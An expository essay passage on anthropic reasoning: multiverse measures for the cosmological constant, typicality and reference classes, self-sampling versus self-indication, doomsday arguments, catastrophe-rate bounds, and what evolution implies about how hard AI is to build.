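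Less dark energy helps such a civilisation in two ways. The civilisation can reach more matter before the expansion carries the rest away, and the final temperature is lower, because accelerating expansion gives empty space a small temperature proportional to √ρΛ. Together, these effects make the number of possible observations proportional to 1/ρΛ when ρΛ is small. With a flat prior, every factor of ten in ρΛ then contributes equally, down to the smallest value that exists. Starkman and Trotta take this value to be about 10⁻³⁷⁷ times ours, based on an estimate of the number of solutions of string theory, and find a probability of only about 10⁻⁵ of measuring a ρΛ at least as large as ours. By their approximate formula, a minimum of one ten-billionth of our value would raise the probability only to about 3 in 10,000. The probability also depends on when observers arise, and is 5 × 10⁻⁴ if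 they arise at a tenth of the present age of our universe and 4 × 10⁻¹² if they arise at ten times that age.

Starkman and Trotta argue only that this weighting is no worse than counting galaxies, and they conclude that anthropic reasoning cannot explain ρΛ. For similar difficulties, they cite a 2005 paper by Aguirre, who also worked on the dark matter calculation, on making predictions in a multiverse.

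They do show that the prediction depends on how "the number of observers" is defined. But their weighting has an obvious weakness, because nearly all the observations it counts would be made in the extremely distant future, by civilisations that had saved their energy until then. We measured ρΛ while stars were still forming. If our measurement were a random draw from all those observations, making it so early would be extraordinary whatever the value of ρΛ.

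*Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle* (2007) also criticizes the usual weighting, but responds by looking for a better measure rather than abandoning anthropic prediction. It points out that regions may differ in how much ordinary matter they have per photon. Counting observers per unit of ordinary matter then gives a different answer from counting them per photon, and there is no evident reason to prefer either.

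### What simulations of star formation add

If the number of observers fell steeply just above our value of ρΛ, the choice of measure would hardly matter. Barnes, Elahi and colleagues tested whether it does in *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant* (2018), using EAGLE, a computer code that simulates how gas cools, forms stars and responds to supernovae and growing black holes. They simulated universes with dark energy densities from zero to 300 times ours, keeping the early conditions and the local physics of star formation the same.

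Even ten times as much dark energy would have little effect on the total number of stars. In our universe, star formation peaked 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang, but the expansion did not begin to accelerate until 7.6 billion years, when most of the matter that will ever fall into galaxies had already fallen in. The number of stars drops substantially only if the dark energy density is more than about 30 times ours.

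Barnes and colleagues then combined the simulations with a flat prior and three measures. Under the measure that counts observers per unit of mass, which Weinberg's successors had used, only about 2 per cent of observers find a ρΛ no larger than ours, and the median is 45 to 60 times our value. Extrapolating beyond the simulated range raises the median to about 200 times our value.

The other two measures count only regions that can be in contact with a single path. The causal patch includes everything that can still affect the path in the future, and is equivalent to what Freivogel calls the causal diamond. Barnes and colleagues use "causal diamond" for a smaller region, the part of the patch that a signal sent from the path at the end of inflation could have reached. With these measures, 73 to 93 per cent of observers find a ρΛ no larger than ours, depending on whether observers appear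 five billion years after their star forms, at a constant rate during its life, or more often around stars rich in heavy elements.

Most of this success comes from geometry. According to *Precision Cosmology and the Landscape*, the mass inside the causal diamond is proportional to 1/√ρΛ, so the measure gives less weight to regions with a lot of dark energy. Once the expansion accelerates, matter also leaves the diamond exponentially fast, so observers who arise later hardly count. When Barnes and colleagues gave every universe the star formation history of a universe without dark energy, the median dark energy density for the causal patch moved only from 0.34 to 0.37 times our value. Weinberg's original idea, that dark energy prevents galaxies from forming, therefore has almost no effect on this version of the prediction.

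Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, used an analytic model instead of simulations, so they could study values of ρΛ up to 100,000 times ours and follow star formation into the infinite future. The share of ordinary matter that ever becomes stars peaks at about 27 per cent and falls below 5 per cent only when ρΛ is more than 100 times ours. With a flat prior, regions with between 10 and 100 times our ρΛ are 90 times as common as those with our value or less, so they contain over 16 times as many stars even if they turn only 5 per cent of their ordinary matter into stars and the others turn 27 per cent. In the full calculation, the median observer measures a ρΛ 539 times ours, and only 0.5 per cent of observers measure one as small as ours.

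That result is much worse for the anthropic explanation than earlier work found, but it is not settled. Sorini and colleagues compare their model with simulations by Oh and colleagues (2022), which put the same probability at 13 per cent using the same kind of count. The 2024 model does not explicitly include the energy that growing black holes release, which could suppress late star formation where dark energy is abundant and so make our value less unusual. Stopping the calculation at 20.7 billion years, as the EAGLE simulations did, raises the probability only to 0.7 per cent, so the difference doesn't come mainly from the distant future.

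Sorini and colleagues conclude that either the anthropic approach is invalid or more constants than ρΛ must vary. They reject the causal measures because these exclude potential observers at early times, when the horizon is small, and because our universe contains pairs of galaxies that could both host observers but are out of contact with each other. They also show that the probability depends strongly on the flat prior. It would be 39 per cent if the prior were flat in the vacuum's energy scale rather than in its density, which is the fourth power of that scale. But they have no independent argument for that prior, and if it were chosen because it gives the right answer, the result would no longer be a prediction.

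### Can observations rule out a measure?

Defenders of anthropic prediction can reply that the choice of measure is less free than these examples suggest, because some measures make absurd predictions. The simplest cutoff, a fixed time on local clocks, leads to the youngness paradox. Suppose the number of new regions grows a thousandfold every minute. Observers who took a minute less to evolve than we did could live in regions that formed a minute later and still arise before the cutoff, so there would be a thousand times as many of them. In typical models of inflation the growth is vastly faster, so almost all observers should find themselves in a universe about as young as one with observers can be, which ours is not. A cutoff based on how far space has stretched largely avoids the problem, because the volume grows only about twentyfold each time distances grow by a factor of 2.7, which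 takes more than ten billion years at the present rate of expansion.

Boltzmann brains are a second test. Empty space in an accelerating universe has a small temperature, so particles will, very rarely, come together by chance to form any given object, including a brain with false memories of a life like ours. Janssen explains that ordinary observers live near the beginning of a region's history, while such brains keep forming forever. A straightforward count therefore makes nearly every observer a Boltzmann brain. We presumably are not, since such a brain would be extremely unlikely to experience a long and orderly series of events. Whether a more careful measure avoids the problem can depend on how long regions like ours last before they decay, which nobody knows.

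These tests do not single out one measure, but the choice of measure matters less for the dark matter prediction than one might expect. Freivogel points out that the cutoff based on stretching also gives a weight of 1/(1 + ζ), at least when one ignores the clumping of matter, because it effectively counts observers per unit of volume. Two quite different measures therefore agree about dark matter when dark energy is fixed.

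A measure can also be tested together with its theory. If someone adopts the causal diamond because it gives a good value for ρΛ, its prediction for dark matter is still a separate test. The causal diamond passes that test, but this is weak evidence because the predicted range is wide and astronomers had already measured the amount of dark matter.

Barnes and colleagues agree that a measure needs testing, but they argue that nobody should choose one to fit the data, since a contrived measure could make any value of ρΛ practically certain. They think the measure should follow from the theory, because a theory that describes every place and time in the multiverse leaves no physical facts for a measure to add. This demand is fair but hard to meet, because even a complete description of infinitely many regions does not determine what fraction of them are of a given kind.

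Tomberg and Dimopoulos (2025), in *Eternal inflation near inflection points*, studied models in which unusually large fluctuations during inflation produce black holes soon after the Big Bang. Inflation increases the volume of space by a factor of e^(3N), where N measures the amount of expansion, so it is eternal if the fraction of space still inflating shrinks no faster than e^(−3N). All the example models they checked meet this condition. Most of the resulting volume lies in regions that are far more uneven on large scales than ours. Observations therefore rule out the combination of these models and weighting regions by volume, but they don't show which of the two to reject.

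Sandora (2025), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, proposes to test the multiverse using what biologists and astronomers will learn about where life can exist. The calculation disfavours, for example, pessimistic assumptions about how often events in a galaxy disrupt habitable planets. Sandora uses "measure" to mean the prior distribution of constants across universes, and reports that reasonable changes to it affect the results much less than changes to the conditions for life. This does not show that the choice of cutoff is unimportant, because the cutoff is separate from the prior.

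Some physicists have tried to derive the weighting from a deeper theory. *Anthropic Bounds on Lambda from the No-Boundary Quantum State* (2013) starts from a proposed quantum state of the universe and aims to show that anthropic selection follows from it without any added principle. No such derivation is generally accepted, and in 2026 Janssen still described the measure problem as unsolved.

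## The same reasoning in arguments about catastrophe, alien life and AI

A measure specifies how to count observers, but we can use the count to predict what we should see only if we can reason as though we were randomly drawn from those observers. This assumption is called typicality, and the set of observers is called the reference class. Arguments about how long humanity will last, how common alien life is and how hard it is to build AI depend on the same assumption, but most have much less physics behind them than the dark matter prediction.

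### Are we typical?

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, imagine two theories about life in the solar system. In the first, intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber us. In the second, Jupiter is empty. If we are typical of the solar system's intelligent beings, we should expect to belong to the larger group, so the fact that we are human is evidence against the first theory. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) supposes that biochemistry gives life on Jupiter a probability of one half, and that there are a trillion Jovians if it exists. Given the 6.57 billion humans of 2007, assuming we are typical cuts that probability to about 0.6 per cent without any observation of Jupiter.

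Hartle and Srednicki consider this absurd and attribute it to what they call the selection fallacy. The calculation multiplies the probability of each theory by H/(H + J), the chance of drawing a human at random from H humans and J Jovians. That would be correct if someone had picked a being at random and told us the result, which nobody did. They would use only the probability that our data occur at least once, which doesn't depend on the number of Jovians.

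In an infinite universe, however, anything possible occurs somewhere. Every axion theory that allows our misalignment angle then predicts a region like ours with certainty, so it wouldn't matter whether most observers see a similar amount of dark matter. Hartle and Srednicki let theorists add a rule for where we are likely to be, if they state it explicitly as a separate hypothesis.

In *Typicality Defended* (2007), Page agrees that nothing selected us but thinks we should calculate as if something had. Suppose a theory predicts one region whose observer sees result A and 999 regions whose observers see result B. Both results certainly exist, so their probabilities of existing add up to 2. But each observer sees only one result, so the probabilities of seeing them should add up to 1, with 0.001 for A and 0.999 for B. Without this requirement, the theory that everything possible exists would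 predict our data perfectly and be very hard to beat. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) makes a similar point about ordinary experiments. If all that matters is that a result occurs somewhere, nobody can reject a theory without knowing how many other laboratories there are, because with enough of them even a very unlikely result will turn up.

Page is right that a science of very large universes needs some rule like this, but the rule does not determine the reference class. Page's own choice is all conscious perceptions, which raises the problem with Jupiter again. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) offers a test that takes a few minutes, in which you compare facts about yourself, such as your country of birth, with the world population. This can show that you are typical of humans, but not that humans are typical of beings nobody has observed.

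A narrower class, containing only observers who share all our data, would exclude Jovians. Azhar (2015), in *Prediction and typicality in multiverse cosmology*, doubts that this solves the problem, because nobody can say exactly what would pick out observers like us. Azhar illustrates why this matters with an argument by Aguirre and Tegmark about dark matter that consists of several kinds of particle. They took the total density as given and assumed that the probability per logarithmic interval of each kind's density ρ grows as ρ^β. If β is similar for all kinds, the most probable outcome is that they contribute about equally.

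Azhar then drops the assumption that we see the most probable outcome. With two kinds, the probability that one makes up a fraction x of the total, relative to an equal split, is

[4x(1 − x)]^β.

With two kinds of dark matter, if the bracket equals 0.01, one kind makes up 99.75 per cent of the total. With ten kinds, the same value gives the leading one 55 per cent. A sufficiently atypical observer therefore sees one dominant kind of dark matter where a typical observer sees several.

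But requiring that we see the most probable outcome is much stricter than requiring that we be a random draw. Azhar considers exponents above 1. At β = 1, one of two kinds of dark matter would already make up over 90 per cent of the total in a fifth of random draws. For two axions with the 2006 prior, β is 1/2 and the figure is 41 per cent. A single dominant kind would then be weak evidence that we are atypical.

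### Self-sampling and self-indication

The self-sampling assumption is that observers should each reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class. The self-indication assumption is that they should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. Before you see your room number, self-sampling alone gives heads and tails equal probability, but self-indication makes tails 100 times as likely. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent of people are if it landed tails, so self-sampling now gives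 heads a probability of 100/101. With self-indication, the two factors of 100 cancel and the odds are even.

The same cancellation solves the problem with Jupiter. Garriga and Vilenkin, in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007), point out that under self-indication, the hypothesis that Jupiter is inhabited gains exactly as much probability from its many observers as it loses by making us atypical. But this reasoning leads to the presumptuous philosopher problem, in which someone who accepts self-indication strongly prefers any theory with an enormous population before looking at any evidence.

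### How often planets are destroyed

Tegmark was also working on catastrophes in 2005. Some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a lump of matter that converts everything it touches. Another fear was vacuum decay, in which space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light. Wilczek co-wrote a safety report in response, arguing that cosmic rays cause similar collisions far more often than any collider does.

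Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's long survival does not by itself show that catastrophes are rare. Even if some catastrophe sterilised a typical neighbourhood every 10,000 years, all observers would find that their own planet had survived so far.

They used the Earth's age instead. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late for a habitable planet. If catastrophes strike any region at a constant rate 1/τ, the share of regions still intact at time t is e^(−t/τ). The formation times that observers find then follow

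f(t) e^(−t/τ),

where f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form, which Tegmark and Bostrom took from simulations. How long observers take to evolve drops out, because it affects planets of all formation dates equally. If τ were a billion years, waiting another five billion would reduce the number of intact regions by a factor of about 150, and almost all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth's late formation implies that τ exceeds 2.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence and 1.1 billion at 99.9 per cent.

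The results are confidence limits, so the calculation doesn't require a prior for τ. It counts habitable planets, and the reference class is the observers on them. Adding the self-indication assumption would strengthen the bound, because rarer catastrophes leave more observers in our position.

Adrian Kent objects in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the factor e^(−t/τ) makes sense only if catastrophes also act before a planet forms, and an asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet. If the risk starts when the planet forms, early and late planets are equally likely to survive any given number of years, so the Earth's formation date puts no bound on τ.

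Kent's objection is correct for asteroids and strangelets but not for vacuum decay, which would also prevent planets from forming later. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use formation dates mainly for vacuum decay. For black holes and strangelets, they give more direct evidence. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into either in 4.6 billion years, and many stars are more than ten billion years old.

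Tegmark and Bostrom also derive a limit of 10⁻¹² per year on the risk from accelerators, assuming that nature triggers such events at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do. Kent replies that the ratio is only ten under the safety report's most conservative assumptions, and that even 10⁻¹² is not obviously acceptable when all future generations are at stake. The bound doesn't cover nuclear war, engineered microbes or any other risk that only technology makes possible.

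### Doomsday in an infinite universe

The doomsday argument applies self-sampling to birth order. Roughly 60 billion people have been born so far. If 100 trillion are eventually born, we are among the first 0.06 per cent, whereas our position is unremarkable if humanity ends after 100 billion births. A random person has a 1/N chance of holding any particular place among N people, so learning our place multiplies the odds of the early end relative to the late one by a thousand.

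Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006), in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, ask what happens if eternal inflation produces infinitely many civilisations like ours, some short-lived and some long-lived. We could have been born in any of them, and more people are born in a long-lived civilisation, so before we consider our birth rank, we are a thousand times more likely to be in any given 100-trillion-person civilisation than in any given 100-billion-person one. This cancels the doomsday factor, and the chance that our civilisation ends early is the share of civilisations that do.

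Our birth rank is still evidence about that share. Suppose we assign a 1 per cent probability to a theory that all civilisations end after 100 billion births, and 99 per cent to one that they all reach 100 trillion. Learning that we were born early raises the probability of the first theory to 91 per cent. Knobe and his coauthors call this universal doomsday. It gives us reason to suspect that solar systems contain more undetected asteroids than we thought, since that would shorten the lives of civilisations everywhere. It gives us no reason to worry more about the orbit of a particular asteroid, which threatens only us.

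Here the prior is a guess about how long civilisations last, and the argument counts people in order of birth. The conclusion depends on who is in the reference class. If it contains only our own civilisation, we are probably doomed. If it contains all the civilisations in our universe, most of them probably end early. If it also contains everyone who might have existed had the universe turned out differently, which amounts to accepting self-indication, neither conclusion follows. Knobe and colleagues set self-indication aside because of the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment, but they don't argue that it is wrong.

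### Alien life and the evolution of intelligence

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, ask what our existence says about life elsewhere. Their method, full indexical conditioning, uses the probability that someone with your exact memories exists and that you are that person in a random draw from all observers. If N planets are suitable and observers arise on each with probability p, the probability of the evidence is proportional to

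1 − (1 − p)^N.

This probability is nearly constant once p is well above 1/N, so our existence is evidence only against values of p so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere. Without the random draw, the probability is proportional to Np instead. If the prior gives every factor of ten in p equal weight, our existence alone then makes it 99.9 per cent certain that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

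Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. Someone born in Wales can treat herself as a random draw from the population of the UK or of the world, because the Welsh share of the world's population is the Welsh share of the UK's population times the UK's share of the world's. This simplifies the reasoning, but the answer still depends on the priors for those shares. We know of only one inhabited planet, so we have little evidence to outweigh them.

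Shulman and Bostrom examine a related argument about AI. Some writers argue that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do the same before long. But everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

The prior here is a degree of belief about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Under self-sampling, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, all observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so its evolution here is no evidence of how hard the process is. Self-indication also takes into account how many such observers there are, which raises the odds of easy over hard evolution by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom note that this would outweigh even evidence against easy evolution of a trillion trillion to one.

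Under self-sampling alone, the evidence has to come from things that observers were not bound to find. Our last common ancestor with the octopus lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence independently. It is therefore unlikely that a great barrier separates simple nervous systems from complex brains. These examples can't show how much luck was involved in the traits that all these animals inherited, such as nervous systems, which evolved only once.

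The timing of our evolution is also evidence against a large number of hard steps, meaning steps that would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ, so among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it does so within a fraction x of the habitable period is xⁿ. On Earth it took about 4.5 billion years of a habitable period of roughly 5.6 billion. With seven hard steps, only about 21 per cent of these planets would produce intelligence that early, and with hundreds practically none would. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But the physicist Brandon Carter, who devised the model, also used it to argue that intelligence is rare, because our evolution took nearly as long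 as the Sun allows.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observer selection weakens the evolutionary argument for AI but does not refute it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, repeats their conclusion. The argument also assumes that engineers can match what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that fully simulating the evolution of nervous systems would take more computing power than another century of exponential growth would supply. Engineers have since made progress by other methods, and their systems' abilities are now much better evidence than the history of life.

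Other papers include AI systems in the reference class. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) suggests that a randomly chosen observer in a large universe might well be artificial, if civilisations commonly build machines that outlast them. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, instead treats the fact that we are human as evidence against a future full of superintelligent AI. Pereira gives larger minds more weight, so our being human would be surprising if such a future were coming. This is the doomsday argument with minds weighted by size, and it depends on the choice of reference class in the same way.

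*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) uses self-sampling to criticise fitting AI systems to observed human behaviour. A sample of humans is biased if the reference class covers every setting in which the systems will operate, though ordinary sampling theory is enough to show this.

### How the axion case compares

The axion prior describes how often each misalignment angle occurs if the theory is right, whereas priors about doomsday and the evolution of intelligence describe a person's confidence and don't come from a theory. Tegmark and his colleagues could also hold biology fixed and count solar systems, which isn't possible when the question is how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

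These differences affect how much the answer can depend on the counting rule. With the 2006 paper's limits on habitability, switching to the causal diamond raised the share of observers who see less dark matter than we do from 8 to about 30 per cent, whereas adding self-indication changes the odds in Shulman and Bostrom's example by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Tegmark and Bostrom's bound on vacuum decay is much more like the axion case, because it compares the known age of the Earth with a calculated distribution of planet ages and needs no estimate of how easily life evolves.
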